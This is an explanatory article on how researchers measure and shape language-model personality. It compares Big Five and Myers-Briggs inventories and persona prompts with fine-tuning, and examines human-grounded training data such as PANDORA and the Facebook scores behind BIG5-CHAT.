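# Shaping the personality of language models: training on human data compared with persona prompts

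## What is a language model's personality, and how is it scored?

In research on large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, "personality" means a consistent pattern in what a model writes. A model whose replies are talkative and cheerful across many conversations counts as extraverted, and one whose replies are full of worry counts as neurotic. The word doesn't imply that the model feels anything. Psychologists usually define human personality as a person's characteristic patterns of thought, feeling and behaviour, but an observer of a model sees only behaviour, in the form of text. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "synthetic" personality to mark this difference, and traces that personality to the vast amount of human writing that models learn from.

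Developers can change a model's personality by describing the one they want in its prompt or by training the model further on examples of it. To tell whether either method has worked, they need terms for describing personalities and a way to score them, and they have mostly taken both from psychology.

### The Big Five

Most personality researchers describe people by five broad traits, known as the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A person can score anywhere from low to high on each trait, and the five scores together make up a trait profile. According to *Latent human traits in the language of social media*, the dominant approaches to personality rest on the lexical hypothesis, the idea that the words people use to describe themselves capture the key features of personality.

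Traits also show in how people write about everything else, so it makes sense to look for them in a program that only writes. *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013) compared the Facebook messages of 75,000 volunteers with their scores on personality tests. A few years earlier, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni did a similar study of 406 bloggers, and The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, picked out some of his more striking words. The adjectives and the examples for neuroticism in the table below come from Schwartz and colleagues, and the other words come from Yarkoni's bloggers.

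| Trait | People high in it tend to be | Words that go with it |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | intellectual, artistic, insightful | "ink" |
| Conscientiousness | self-controlled, responsible, thorough | "completed"; less often "boring" |
| Extraversion | outgoing, talkative, active | "drinks"; less often "computer" |
| Agreeableness | trusting, kind, generous | "wonderful" |
| Neuroticism | anxious, depressive, touchy | "sick of", "depressed" |

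These are tendencies across many people, and a single word doesn't reveal anyone's personality. Finding them takes a lot of text. Yarkoni's blogs yielded only 13 words with a significant link to conscientiousness, while the Facebook messages yielded thousands. Few people would have guessed some of the links in the larger set. For example, people low in neuroticism mentioned snowboarding, church and meetings more, and introverts wrote more about anime. A developer who describes an introvert from intuition would probably leave out anime, while a model trained on introverts' posts may pick it up even if the developer doesn't want it to. Schwartz and colleagues also warn against applying findings from one kind of writing to another, since language depends so much on its setting.

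### Why not Myers-Briggs?

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a different scheme that many readers will know, sorts people into 16 types. *Humanizing LLMs*, a survey by Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), explains that its questions force a choice between two options, and the answers put the respondent on one side of each of four divides: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. The result is a four-letter code such as INTJ.

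Psychologists judge any such test by its reliability, which is how consistent its results are across items, wordings and repetitions, and its validity, which is how well it measures what it claims to measure.

Critics fault the MBTI on both. Pittenger's *Measuring the MBTI... And Coming Up Short* cites several studies in which as many as half of the people who retook the test, after as little as five weeks, got a different type. The trade article *A Critique of The Myers Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)* quotes this passage. Sorting people into types is probably part of the problem. Someone who scores near a dividing line can get a different type by changing an answer or two, a change that would barely move a score on a continuous scale.

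The types themselves also look doubtful. *Reinterpreting the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator from the perspective of the five-factor model* (1989) compared 468 adults' MBTI results with their ratings on a Big Five questionnaire, some given by themselves and some by people who knew them. It found no support for distinct types. The MBTI did measure four fairly independent dimensions that overlapped with four of the Big Five, so the test is not worthless. Its publisher, The Myers-Briggs Company, rejects the criticism altogether and cites several kinds of validation study in *Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)* (2020).

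The Big Five have a stronger record than the MBTI. *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses them for a large dataset of dialogue that expresses personality, because researchers have validated them across cultures and found that they predict outcomes such as job performance and mental health. Computer scientists still use the MBTI, largely for convenience. *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (Krabbe and Shi, 2026) acknowledges the criticism of the MBTI but uses it because four either-or labels are easier to work with and check than five continuous scores.

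### Scoring an inventory

An inventory is a standard questionnaire whose ratings add up to trait scores. The *Big Five Inventory (BFI)*, as presented by John and Srivastava in 1999, has 44 short phrases that complete the sentence "I see myself as someone who...". The respondent rates each one from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Each phrase counts toward one trait: eight for extraversion, eight for neuroticism, nine for agreeableness, nine for conscientiousness, and ten for openness.

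Sixteen of the 44 items are reverse-keyed, so agreement counts against the trait. "Is reserved" belongs to the extraversion scale, but people who agree with it are describing themselves as introverted. The scorer therefore subtracts the rating from 6, so a 1 becomes a 5 and a 2 becomes a 4.

Suppose a respondent gives "is talkative" a 4, "is full of energy" a 5 and "is reserved" a 2. The 2 counts as 4, and the average is

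(4 + 5 + 4) / 3 = 4.33,

which is well towards the extraverted end. A real extraversion score averages all eight items in the same way.

Reverse-keyed items limit the distortion from a respondent who agrees with everything. Someone who marked 5 on all eight extraversion items would get 5 for each of the five ordinary items and 1 for each of the three reversed ones, an average of 3.5 instead of 5. This matters a good deal with models. *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, reports that researchers have seen models tend towards identical answers whatever the context.

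The scoring guide in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* adds the ratings up instead of averaging them, so extraversion runs from 8 to 40 and openness from 10 to 50. Anyone comparing scores from two studies first has to check which method each used. A newer edition, the BFI-2, divides the five traits into 15 narrower ones and, according to Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)*, renames neuroticism "negative emotionality" and openness "open-mindedness".

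The other inventory often used in work on models is the IPIP-NEO, an open-source questionnaire for the same five traits. The original has 300 items, and Dong and colleagues list later versions of 120 and 60. Longer questionnaires give somewhat steadier scores. If one extraversion answer changes from 1 to 5, the trait's average moves by half a point on the BFI but by only about 0.17 on the 120-item IPIP-NEO, which has 24 items per trait.

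### How a model fills in a questionnaire

A person answers an item by circling a number. To have a model answer it, a researcher puts the item in a prompt (the text the model receives as input), along with the five options and a request to choose one. In an example from Wen and colleagues, the prompt contains the statement "I see myself as someone who is helpful and unselfish with others" (the seventh BFI item), the scale from 1 to 5, and an instruction to write a number.

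The model then produces text, and the researcher has to find the number in it. Developers have set up most chat models to decline questions about personal opinions and experiences, so a model may refuse a plain request. Researchers have avoided refusals by allowing only a number as the reply, rewording the items in the third person, or giving the model a role to play.

Serapio-García and colleagues avoided the reply altogether. A language model works by computing how probable each possible continuation of a text is, so they looked at the probabilities directly. For each item they compared the five options as continuations of the prompt and recorded the likeliest:

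answer = the option *k* in {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} with the highest log P(*k* | prompt).

For example, if a model assigned a probability of 0.5 to "4" and 0.3 to "5", its answer would be 4. Each item was presented on its own, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

A single run of this kind gives one score, which may depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore varied the text around the items. They put one of 50 short self-descriptions in front (such as "I like to remodel homes") and changed the phrasing of the instruction and the scale, for a total of 1,250 combinations per model. They used the spread of scores to calculate reliability and validity, much as a psychologist would with a sample of people. Researchers still disagree about whether questionnaires made for people measure anything comparable in a model. Serapio-García and colleagues themselves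 suggest that a model might rate itself as agreeable but behave differently in other tasks. For this reason, some researchers score free writing instead, using word counts, trained classifiers or human readers.

### Prompts and weights

A model's response to a given text depends on its weights, the numbers that developers set by training it on large amounts of text. The models discussed here have billions of them. A prompt does not change the weights. If a developer puts the line "You are the life of the party" at the start of a conversation, sociable replies become more likely while the line is there. Once the developer removes it, the line has no effect on the next conversation.

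Further training changes the model's weights. The developer collects example replies in the style of, say, a highly conscientious person, and a training program adjusts the weights step by step to make such replies more probable. The model then tends to reply in that style without any instruction, in every conversation that runs on those weights. Wen and colleagues call this "editing" a personality, and they call the use of prompts "inducing" one.

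Prompting takes far fewer resources than training, which requires access to the model's weights, a set of examples and computing time. A developer can also do both. Krabbe and Shi trained their models on personality-labelled text and also gave them, at every turn of a dialogue, the personality type of the character about to speak.

### Why anyone wants to set a personality

Companies want their assistants to have a recognisable manner, game designers want characters who differ from one another, and a tutoring program may work better if it is patient. Dong and colleagues list education and mental-health support among the fields starting to use such models, and point out that a model's traits may subtly influence the people who talk to it, especially adolescents.

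Social scientists want to use models in a more demanding way, as stand-ins for people in surveys ("silicon samples") or in simulated societies. Krabbe and Shi had pairs of simulated characters decide who should lead a team meeting, plan how to distribute medical supplies after a disaster, and argue in a supermarket over a mask rule.

These uses have different requirements. A tutor has to be patient, but it hardly matters whether its patience resembles a real person's. A simulated population is of little use unless its members differ in the ways real people do. The case for training on human writing is therefore strongest for simulation, and a company that only wants a friendlier assistant may not need that training.

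Li and colleagues argue against prompting partly because it can make the test circular. Prompt writers often take their descriptions from the questionnaires they later use to test the model. For example, Li and colleagues object to the prompt "You are the life of the party", and Serapio-García and colleagues quote "I am the life of the party" as a questionnaire item. A model that agrees with the item after reading the prompt may only be repeating what it was given. Li and colleagues add that such descriptions make little sense for a program that attends no parties, and that they produce shallow traits, at worst caricatures, because they leave out how people with the trait write. They instead trained models on 100,000 dialogues steered by a model that had learned from Facebook posts with known trait scores, and they report that this beat prompting on both the BFI and the IPIP-NEO.

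However, a 2024 survey by Wen and colleagues described studies in which prompting did better than training on most measures. Krabbe and Shi trained two small models on forum posts and everyday dialogue, then had other language models guess which personality each character in newly generated dialogues was meant to have. Given the same prompts, the trained models expressed the assigned personalities no better than the untrained ones. The judging models often disagreed, so this is weak evidence against training.

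It also does not flatly contradict Li and colleagues, who scored Big Five questionnaires, whereas Krabbe and Shi scored conversations by Myers-Briggs type. Training could change how a model answers a questionnaire but add little to how it talks once a prompt has assigned it a character.

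## How do persona prompts produce a trait?

A persona prompt works by adding to the text that a language model continues. Without one, the model draws its next token (a word or a piece of one) from

P(next token | conversation so far),

and with one it draws from

P(next token | persona prompt, conversation so far).

Models learn from human writing, in which descriptions of outgoing people tend to appear alongside outgoing talk. A prompt that describes an outgoing person therefore makes outgoing replies more probable. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the whole effect comes from its wording. Researchers have tried prompts ranging from a single line to a long list of numbered traits.

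### From one line to ten example replies

The simplest prompt only names the trait, as in "You are a person with high openness." It is easy to write, but a weak model may not respond as intended. Cho and Cheong (2025), in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, tried one-line prompts on Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, and scored it on a 1,000-item questionnaire. The model's extraversion score was 3.89 out of 5 without a prompt and fell to 2.85 when the prompt called it an extraverted person. The prompts for the other four traits also lowered the scores for those traits.

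More capable models need little more than a simple prompt and a short explanation of the trait. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) tested four models with three simple prompts from earlier work, adding a short explanation of the trait each time. The models averaged 85.2 out of 100 across eight traits, set high or low. GPT-4 scored 95.2, while the much smaller Llama2-7B-chat scored 73.3.

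A list of adjectives gives the model more information and lets the prompt writer ask for a trait in degrees. Serapio-García and colleagues started from a list of paired opposites, such as "silent" and "talkative", that psychologists use to mark the low and high ends of each Big Five trait. They extended the list to 104 adjectives and added qualifiers to get nine levels. For this pair, level 1 is "extremely silent", level 2 "very silent", level 3 "silent" and level 4 "a bit silent". Level 5 is neither silent nor talkative, and levels 6 to 9 run from "a bit talkative" to "extremely talkative", with the same qualifiers in reverse order.

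At level 7 for extraversion, the prompt included the sentence "I'm extraverted, energetic, talkative, bold, active, assertive, and adventurous." At level 4, the sentence began "I'm a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent" and continued in the same way.

A prompt writer can also have a model write part of the prompt. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022) do this in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, using a method they call Personality Prompting, or P². It starts from the name of a trait, finds keywords that go with it, and has a language model expand them into a fuller description. For extraversion, "outgoing" and "energetic" might become a few sentences about somebody who starts conversations and dislikes silence. The method draws on what the model has already learned about such people, which may be more than the prompt writer would think to mention.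 Jiang and colleagues report that P² worked well, but Cho and Cheong got a much weaker result on Alpaca-7B. The model's extraversion score with P² was 3.86, far above its score with the one-line prompt but no higher than with no prompt.

Cho and Cheong propose giving the model numbers instead. Their method, Big5-Scaler, explains each trait in a sentence and assigns it a score, for example "Your openness score is 80 out of 100." The short version covers the five broad traits, and the long version covers 30 narrower ones, such as anxiety and orderliness. On Alpaca-7B, the short version raised extraversion to 4.37. On three newer open models, Cho and Cheong varied one trait's score at a time from 0 to 90 in steps of ten, kept the others at 50, and compared the assigned scores with the questionnaire results. The correlation was above 0.85 in most cases, but sometimes much lower. For openness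 in Llama 3 8B, the short prompt gave correlations of 0.49 on the BFI and −0.24 on the IPIP-NEO.

A model set to 80 can score far from 80 even when assigned and measured scores are highly correlated. When Cho and Cheong assigned random profiles, the typical gap between the two scores (the root mean squared error) was between 21 and 33 points out of 100, depending on the model and the prompt. If the assigned scores covered the scale evenly, a model that always scored 50, whatever its prompt, would miss by about 30 points. Llama 3 8B did no better than that in any version. The best result came from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, with the short prompt and a scale of 0 to 10.

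Matching real people was even harder. Cho and Cheong gave the IPIP-NEO to 17 graduate students, wrote each student's scores into a prompt, and had the model take the same test. The error was about 1.8, compared with about 2.0 for random scores.

A demonstration prompt shows the model how someone with the trait talks, without any description. Li and colleagues used ten dialogues picked at random from their own dataset. For high agreeableness, one dialogue might show a friend sharing news of a failed exam and getting a warm reply. Llama 3 70B picked up the traits from these examples, but less strongly than from written instructions. On the BFI, it averaged 4.1 for high levels and 2.2 for low ones, compared with 5.0 and 1.6 with instructions. With these examples in its prompt, the smaller Llama 3 8B became too bad at following instructions to give usable answers.

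### How closely do scores follow the nine levels?

In the later version of their 2023 preprint, Serapio-García and colleagues tested their graded adjectives on 12 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o. They combined each of 45 profiles (five traits at nine levels) with the same 50 self-descriptions as in their other tests, which made 2,250 prompts. Each model answered all 300 items of the IPIP-NEO under every prompt, giving 675,000 answers per model. Each prompt mentioned only the trait it was meant to change.

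Rank correlation measures how closely the resulting scores followed the nine levels. It is 1 when every step up in level goes with a step up in score and 0 when the two are unrelated. Averaged over the five traits, the correlation was at least 0.80 for 11 of the 12 models. The exception was Llama 2-Chat 7B, whose correlation fell to 0.56 for openness.

Rank correlation measures only whether scores follow the order of the levels, so it can be high even when the scores barely change. Mistral 7B Instruct had a correlation of 0.80 for extraversion, yet its median score rose by less than one point from the lowest level to the highest. The table gives median scores at levels 1 and 9 for some of the models.

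| Model | Extraversion, level 1 → level 9 | Neuroticism, level 1 → level 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 2.32 → 3.10 | 2.75 → 3.44 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 1.32 → 3.87 | 2.97 → 3.50 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 1.07 → 4.72 | 1.45 → 4.46 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 1.07 → 4.98 | 1.15 → 4.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.02 → 4.90 | 1.27 → 4.60 |

The larger models cover nearly the whole scale. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones probably follow such prompts at least as well.

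Traits that a prompt didn't target stayed fairly steady, although conscientiousness and neuroticism drifted somewhat. Setting all five traits at once was harder, but it is the more realistic task, since a simulated person needs a whole profile. When Serapio-García and colleagues tried all 32 combinations of "extremely high" and "extremely low", the average distance between the low and high scores shrank from 3.67 points to 2.53 for Flan-PaLM 540B, Google's largest model in the test, and from 2.01 to 0.62 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

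Questionnaire answers are only numbers, so the researchers also had four of the larger models write social media posts under the same 2,250 prompts. They scored the posts with Apply Magic Sauce, a program trained on people's status updates to estimate personality from text. The average correlation between the prompted trait level and the program's estimate ranged from 0.68 for Flan-PaLM 540B to 0.82 for GPT-4o. For openness in Flan-PaLM, the correlation was only 0.47. The prompts therefore changed free writing too, at least in standalone posts.

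### Does the test just repeat the prompt?

Li and colleagues' complaint about circular testing applies most clearly to prompts that copy questionnaire items. Serapio-García and colleagues used adjectives instead, but their prompts still overlap heavily in meaning with the test. They matched the adjectives to the 30 narrower traits that the IPIP-NEO measures, and a specialist in psychological testing wrote more where a trait had too few. If a model is prompted to be "extremely talkative" and then agrees that it is the life of the party, it has interpreted the adjective correctly and kept to its role, which is a much smaller achievement than having a consistent manner.

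Other kinds of test help, but some of them share the problem. The posts that Flan-PaLM wrote under "extremely high" neuroticism were full of words like "hate", "stressed", "nervous" and "depressed". The last two are also on the list of adjectives for high neuroticism. The model may therefore have been partly repeating its instructions, and a program that scores vocabulary would count that repetition as personality. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* used a separate test of about 8,000 multiple-choice questions, but these were based on existing inventories, including the BFI, which was also the source of the explanations in the prompts.

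Better evidence comes from features of language that no prompt writer would mention. In *Can LLMs Generate Behaviors for Embodied Virtual Agents Based on Personality Traits?*, Han, Kwon and colleagues (2025) prompted a GPT model to play an introvert or an extravert and had it talk to a second agent with no set personality. In one scenario, it played a buyer who wanted a refund from a seller who wanted a bad review taken down. The researchers then ran the dialogues through LIWC, a standard program that counts words by category.

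The extraverted buyer scored more than three times as high as the introverted one on "you" words and more than twice as high on social words. It also used more pronouns and conjunctions. The introverted buyer used more tentative words and more words about thinking. Of the 15 categories the researchers list as significantly different, 14 differed in the direction that earlier research on personality and language would predict.

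The model had probably learned how extraverts talk, since it is hard to see how else a description of one could affect its use of conjunctions. However, the experiment was small, with ten dialogues per scenario, and covered only extraversion, which is probably the easiest trait to hear in a conversation. Han and colleagues also report that people could recognise the traits, but those people were watching an animated figure with gestures and a voice chosen to match, so they weren't judging the words alone.

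Prompted traits were hard to detect in Cho and Cheong's dialogues. They gave pairs of agents random Big5-Scaler profiles, had them talk for 20 turns, and asked three other language models which agent was higher in a given trait, or whether the two were about equal. The judges were right in 35% to 47% of cases, depending on the judge and on the model that wrote the dialogue, while guessing would be right a third of the time. Some of the pairs must have had similar scores, which would make the task harder. Even so, these are poor results for a method whose questionnaire correlations mostly exceed 0.85. The overlap between prompt and test probably makes the effect of prompting look larger on a questionnaire than it is in conversation, though it doesn't account for the whole effect.

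### Parties and caricatures

Li and colleagues also object that a program doesn't go to parties. That is true, but it may not matter much to how prompting works, because a model can continue a text about a partygoer without having been to a party. The self-descriptions that Serapio-García and colleagues added, such as "I like to remodel homes", are also false of a program, but the scores still followed the nine levels.

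The complaint is stronger against the questionnaire. When a person agrees with "I am the life of the party", other people could report on how that person behaves at parties. A model doesn't go to parties, so its answer is informative only if it goes with some difference in how the model writes.

A prompt writer can get around the problem by describing writing habits, such as long replies or frequent questions. Demonstration prompts avoid it altogether because they contain only things that people with the trait might say. They did worse than descriptions in Li and colleagues' own test, but that result is hard to interpret. The test was a questionnaire, which gives descriptions an advantage because they resemble the questions.

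Li and colleagues also say that prompted traits can turn into caricatures, though they cite earlier work for this and don't test it separately. Cho and Cheong print an example, part of a conversation about animals in which a character called Alex has an openness score of 0 out of 10 and an agreeableness score of 1. In two short replies, Alex sighs deeply, frowns, rolls his eyes, snorts, shakes his head and crosses his arms, which is more than most disagreeable people would do in so short an exchange.

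However, Alex's scores are close to the bottom of the scale, and a prompt that asks for an extreme should produce one. Graded prompts are partly meant to avoid extreme scores by using phrases such as "a bit silent", which describes many ordinary people. Training can produce extreme scores too. In Li and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3 70B, the trained models also averaged 5.0 on the BFI when set to high levels.

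A milder qualifier doesn't remove stereotypes in a prompt's wording. Serapio-García and colleagues found that a model set to extremely low openness wrote posts with conservative political views, and they suspect a bias in the training data. Their own list of trait markers may have contributed, since it includes "socially conservative" for low openness. That choice follows the IPIP-NEO personality test, which treats liberalism as part of openness. But a developer who only wanted an assistant with conventional tastes could end up with one that has political opinions.

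### Does a persona fade in a long conversation?

The persona will probably fade during a long conversation, because the prompt normally stands at the start and every message adds text after it. A 50-word prompt makes up a third of a 150-word conversation, but only one per cent of a 5,000-word one. Serapio-García and colleagues point out that models handle long inputs less well than short ones, and that models without instruction tuning (training to follow requests) give too much weight to the most recent text. The model's own replies also become part of what it reads. Replies that stay in character may help maintain the persona, but a few neutral ones could set a pattern for the rest.

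This needs careful measurement. Cho and Cheong joined the first nine of each agent's ten replies in a 20-turn dialogue and calculated how similar the tenth was to them. One similarity measure gave 0.999 for all three models, a second gave about 0.5, and a third, PersonaCLR, designed to compare characters' styles of speech, gave about 0.8. Cho and Cheong conclude that the personalities remained stable.

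The numbers don't really support that conclusion, because they have no baseline. The replies in a dialogue share a topic and come from the same model, so they would resemble each other even if the agent had no persona. A measure that gives 0.999 every time probably can't distinguish speakers. Joining the first nine replies also hides any gradual change among them. If the persona had faded by the fourth reply, six of the nine joined replies would be neutral, and a neutral tenth reply would match those well.

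The other experiments are too short to settle the question. Han and colleagues ended their dialogues after at most ten turns, and Serapio-García and colleagues scored single posts and left conversations of several turns for future work.

A trained model should have an advantage here, since its weights affect the thousandth reply as much as the first, but Li and colleagues' experiments don't show this either. They trained on dialogues with a single exchange and measured the result with questionnaires. They also named the trait and its level in the prompt when testing the trained models, so those models had a persona prompt too. A fair comparison would score each reply separately over a conversation of hundreds of turns for three models: a prompted model, a trained model with no persona prompt, and an ordinary model as the baseline.

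### The case for prompts

For many uses, the practical advantages of prompts outweigh these doubts. A prompt only adds some text for the model to read each time, and it works on models whose weights are private, such as GPT-4o, which followed the nine levels about as well as any model in the test.

A developer can also change a prompt in the middle of a conversation. Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines*, built a system for medical education that does this automatically, so that students can practise calming a tense exchange. A small classifier or a prompted model scores each message for dominance and warmth. The system then chooses a state for the simulated character on each dimension, for example somewhere between cold and warm. Each state has its own prewritten piece of prompt, which the system adds to the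 instructions for the next reply.

The choice of state is partly random. The character's current state gets half the weight in the calculation, which keeps the personality from changing abruptly, while its default state and the user's behaviour get a tenth each. The rest goes to the probabilities from the previous turn. If a student stays calm, the character can soften step by step. Pielage and colleagues report that the character adapted to the user and that the user's behaviour changed in response. Because only the prompt changes, they can switch to a newer underlying model without retraining it. Producing these changes of state by training would require a separately trained version of the model for each state, or a way to adjust the model's internals while it runs.

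Finally, an auditor who finds "extremely unsympathetic" in an assistant's prompt knows what the developer wanted, whereas no one can read a trait off billions of weights. But a prompt's wording doesn't reliably predict its effect. In Cho and Cheong's tests on Alpaca-7B, every prompt that called for high neuroticism lowered the score, from 3.01 with no prompt to between 2.60 and 2.83. They suggest that safety training discourages models from expressing anxiety or anger. That can't be a general barrier, since GPT-4o reached 4.60 when Serapio-García and colleagues asked for the same trait. An auditor would have to run the model to find out whether a given prompt raises or lowers the score.

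## What is human-grounded personality data, and how human is it?

To train a model to write like an introvert, a developer needs text associated with introversion, and introverts are the obvious source. Human-grounded data is text that people wrote, labelled with their traits, or text generated by a model that learned from such writing. This definition covers both an essay by a student who filled in a personality questionnaire and a chat reply generated by a model. Some researchers use the term more broadly. In a table comparing datasets, Li and colleagues classify a set of 400 essays as human-grounded, although the dataset's title includes the words "synthetic generated".

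### Text with traits attached

Researchers have to choose between good labels and large amounts of text, because few people will both fill in a questionnaire and share their writing.

The Essays set, from a 1999 study by the psychologists James Pennebaker and Laura King, has good labels because the students who wrote about their thoughts and experiences also answered a standard Big Five questionnaire. It has 2,468 essays, averaging 672 words, with each writer labeled high or low on each trait. Many early programs for detecting personality in text were trained on it, according to *Exploring the Interplay between Musical Preferences and Personality* (2025). But under 1.7 million words is very little for training a language model, and with only high and low labels, a slightly shy student and a recluse get the same label.

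Facebook provided much more text. In *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*, Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2014) collected the writing and questionnaire scores of 66,732 users. The best-known collection of this kind, myPersonality, came from a Facebook application, and *Exploring the Interplay between Musical Preferences and Personality* describes it as controversial.

In *PANDORA Talks* (2020), Gjurković, Karan and colleagues present PANDORA, a dataset of comments by about 10,000 users of the discussion site Reddit, some 1,600 of whom have Big Five labels. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) puts the total at 17,640,062 comments, more than 1,700 per user. According to *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), the users declared their own traits in comments or in "flairs", short tags beside their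 usernames. The researchers did not give them a questionnaire. About 9,000 users gave a Myers-Briggs type. The quality of these labels depends on which test each person took and how honestly they reported the result. People who display a personality type next to their name are also probably more interested in such tests than most.

A popular dataset on the data-sharing site Kaggle has the same weakness to a greater degree. Its posts come from a forum about personality types, and its labels are the Myers-Briggs types the writers gave themselves. The posts often discuss those types, so a model can learn to recognise INTJs by their mentions of being INTJs. Journal entries on Reddit are another possible source. They tend to be more personal than comments, but their writers seldom attach test results, so somebody else has to estimate their traits.

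A cleaner approach is to ask people about their personality directly. For *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*, researchers recruited 1,105 active Reddit users, who answered a Big Five questionnaire and agreed to have their activity collected. However, the sample is small, and all the participants came from fiction-writing communities.

| Corpus | Text | Origin of the trait labels |
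|---|---|---|
| Essays | 2,468 student essays | Questionnaire, reduced to high or low |
| PANDORA | 17.6 million Reddit comments | Users' own statements |
| Kaggle Myers-Briggs posts | Posts from a personality forum | Users' own statements |
| PsychGenerator | 846,304 Facebook posts | Probably a program's estimate (see below) |

These corpora also contain little usable conversation. Essays and Facebook posts are mostly not written as replies. Reddit comments are, but PANDORA groups them by user and loses the order of the discussion, so *AI-human hybrid conversations* had to re-collect the full threads for 600 posts to find out who was replying to what. Because a chat assistant has to reply to users, developers must turn this material into dialogue before training one on it.

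### Where do PsychGenerator's scores come from?

The human element in Li and colleagues' dataset, BIG5-CHAT, comes from PsychGenerator, which they describe as a collection of Facebook posts, each paired with its author's Big Five scores. The people who wrote the posts probably did not answer a questionnaire, though most readers would assume from this description that they had.

Li and colleagues cite *PsychAdapter*, by Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), as the source for the 846,304 Facebook posts. That paper never mentions those posts and describes a different collection of 681,288 blog posts and 500,000 tweets. It explains how its own texts got their scores, and the method does not involve a questionnaire completed by the people who wrote them.

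Vu and colleagues started from earlier studies in which participants had supplied both their writing and their questionnaire scores. One of these was Pennebaker and King's. For each participant *p*, a program measured how much of the writing fell under each of 2,000 topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together on Facebook. Call this list of numbers *X_p* and the participant's score on a trait *s_p*. The program then looked for the set of weights *W* that made the total error

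Σ (*s_p* − *W* · *X_p*)²

as small as possible. A topic that extraverts used more than introverts would tend to get a positive weight for extraversion. Finally, the program applied the same weights to each blog post or tweet *m*:

estimated score of *m* = *W* · *X_m*.

The score therefore describes the message rather than the person who wrote it. If parties carry a positive weight for extraversion, an introvert who writes about enjoying one gets a high score for that post, and an extravert who complains about a broken computer may get a low one. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers normally score people instead of messages, and they put "estimated" in quotation marks.

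PsychGenerator's scores may have a different origin, since its texts are different. But the two probably share a method, because the name "PsychGenerator" still appears in a caption in *PsychAdapter*, apparently left over from an earlier version. A test that Li and colleagues ran themselves provides stronger evidence.

They trained a classifier, built on the language model RoBERTa-Large, to predict the five scores from the text of a post. On posts it had not seen, it distinguished high scores from low ones correctly 93.8% of the time. That accuracy is suspiciously high. A typical post is a few sentences or a fragment, and Yarkoni had found very few words clearly linked to conscientiousness even in whole blogs, so it's hard to believe that a single post reveals its author's conscientiousness so reliably. The result would be easy to explain if a program had calculated the scores from the words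 in the post, because the classifier would only have to learn that calculation.

The same kind of classifier did badly on the Essays, whose labels do come from questionnaires. When Li and colleagues trained and tested it on the Essays, its accuracy was between 50% and 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Adding the Facebook posts to its training data did not help.

Li and colleagues conclude that the Essays are a poor test of their classifier. They have a point, since the essays are long and reflective while the posts are short and casual. There are also few essays to train on, and RoBERTa can process only about 500 tokens at a time, so it may not have processed the later part of many essays. But none of this explains why the Facebook scores are so easy to predict.

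Another possible explanation is that the classifier recognised writers' styles, because posts by the same person appeared in both the training and test sets. This seems unlikely, since it would have had to recognise a style from a sentence or two. Li and colleagues report that the median age of the people who wrote the posts was 22, so somebody must have known or estimated their ages, and questionnaire scores for them may exist too. Still, on balance, the numbers attached to the posts look like estimates from the text.

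In its press release about PsychAdapter, *Today's AI talks like nobody. New research gives it real personality* (2026), Vanderbilt University says that the program's language is based on real human data and not on "an LLM's guess at what an extravert sounds like." People wrote the training text, but a program much simpler than a language model estimated which parts of it sound extraverted.

That guess has some value, because it is ultimately based on people's questionnaire answers and reflects links between words and traits that a prompt writer might miss. But it favours the most typical signs of a trait. When set to extraversion three standard deviations above the average, PsychAdapter produced "the night is young and the party is just beginning". When set to the opposite, it produced text about books and a repaired computer. Real extraverts post about parties more often than introverts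 do, but they also post about the weather, and an estimator of this kind scores those posts as less extraverted.

### From posts to 100,000 dialogues

Li and colleagues wanted a model that could reply to people, but Facebook posts are not replies. So they trained small models on the posts and used those models to influence a larger one as it generated dialogue.

They first sorted the posts by their score on one trait, labelled the top third "high" and the bottom third "low", and then repeated this for the other four traits. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top third starts less than half a standard deviation above the average, so "high extraversion" includes many posts that are only slightly more outgoing than usual. The labels also don't record the degree of a trait. A post just above the line gets the same label as the most outgoing one in the collection, whereas Serapio-García and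 colleagues could use their graded prompts to ask for "a bit talkative".

Next, Li and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of Llama 3 8B, one per trait, to make what they call expert generators. Each training example gave the trait, its level and the first five words of a post, and the model had to write the rest. One post began "who's got time to eat?" and went on to suggest a can of frosting. They also tried giving only the first word, but five worked better. Each expert learned to write posts both high and low in its trait.

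The situations for the dialogues came from *SODA* (2022), a collection of over a million short conversations written by GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Li and colleagues picked 10,000 scenarios at random and kept a line by one speaker in each. They then generated ten new replies for the other speaker, one for the high and one for the low level of each trait. This produced 100,000 dialogues of a single exchange, 20,000 for each trait.

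Llama 3 70B, the larger model, wrote the replies with the relevant expert steering it. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a more probable token. Li and colleagues had both models score the options and added the scores together, with the expert's counting half:

z = z_base + 0.5 × z_expert.

They then used greedy decoding, which means always taking the token with the highest score.

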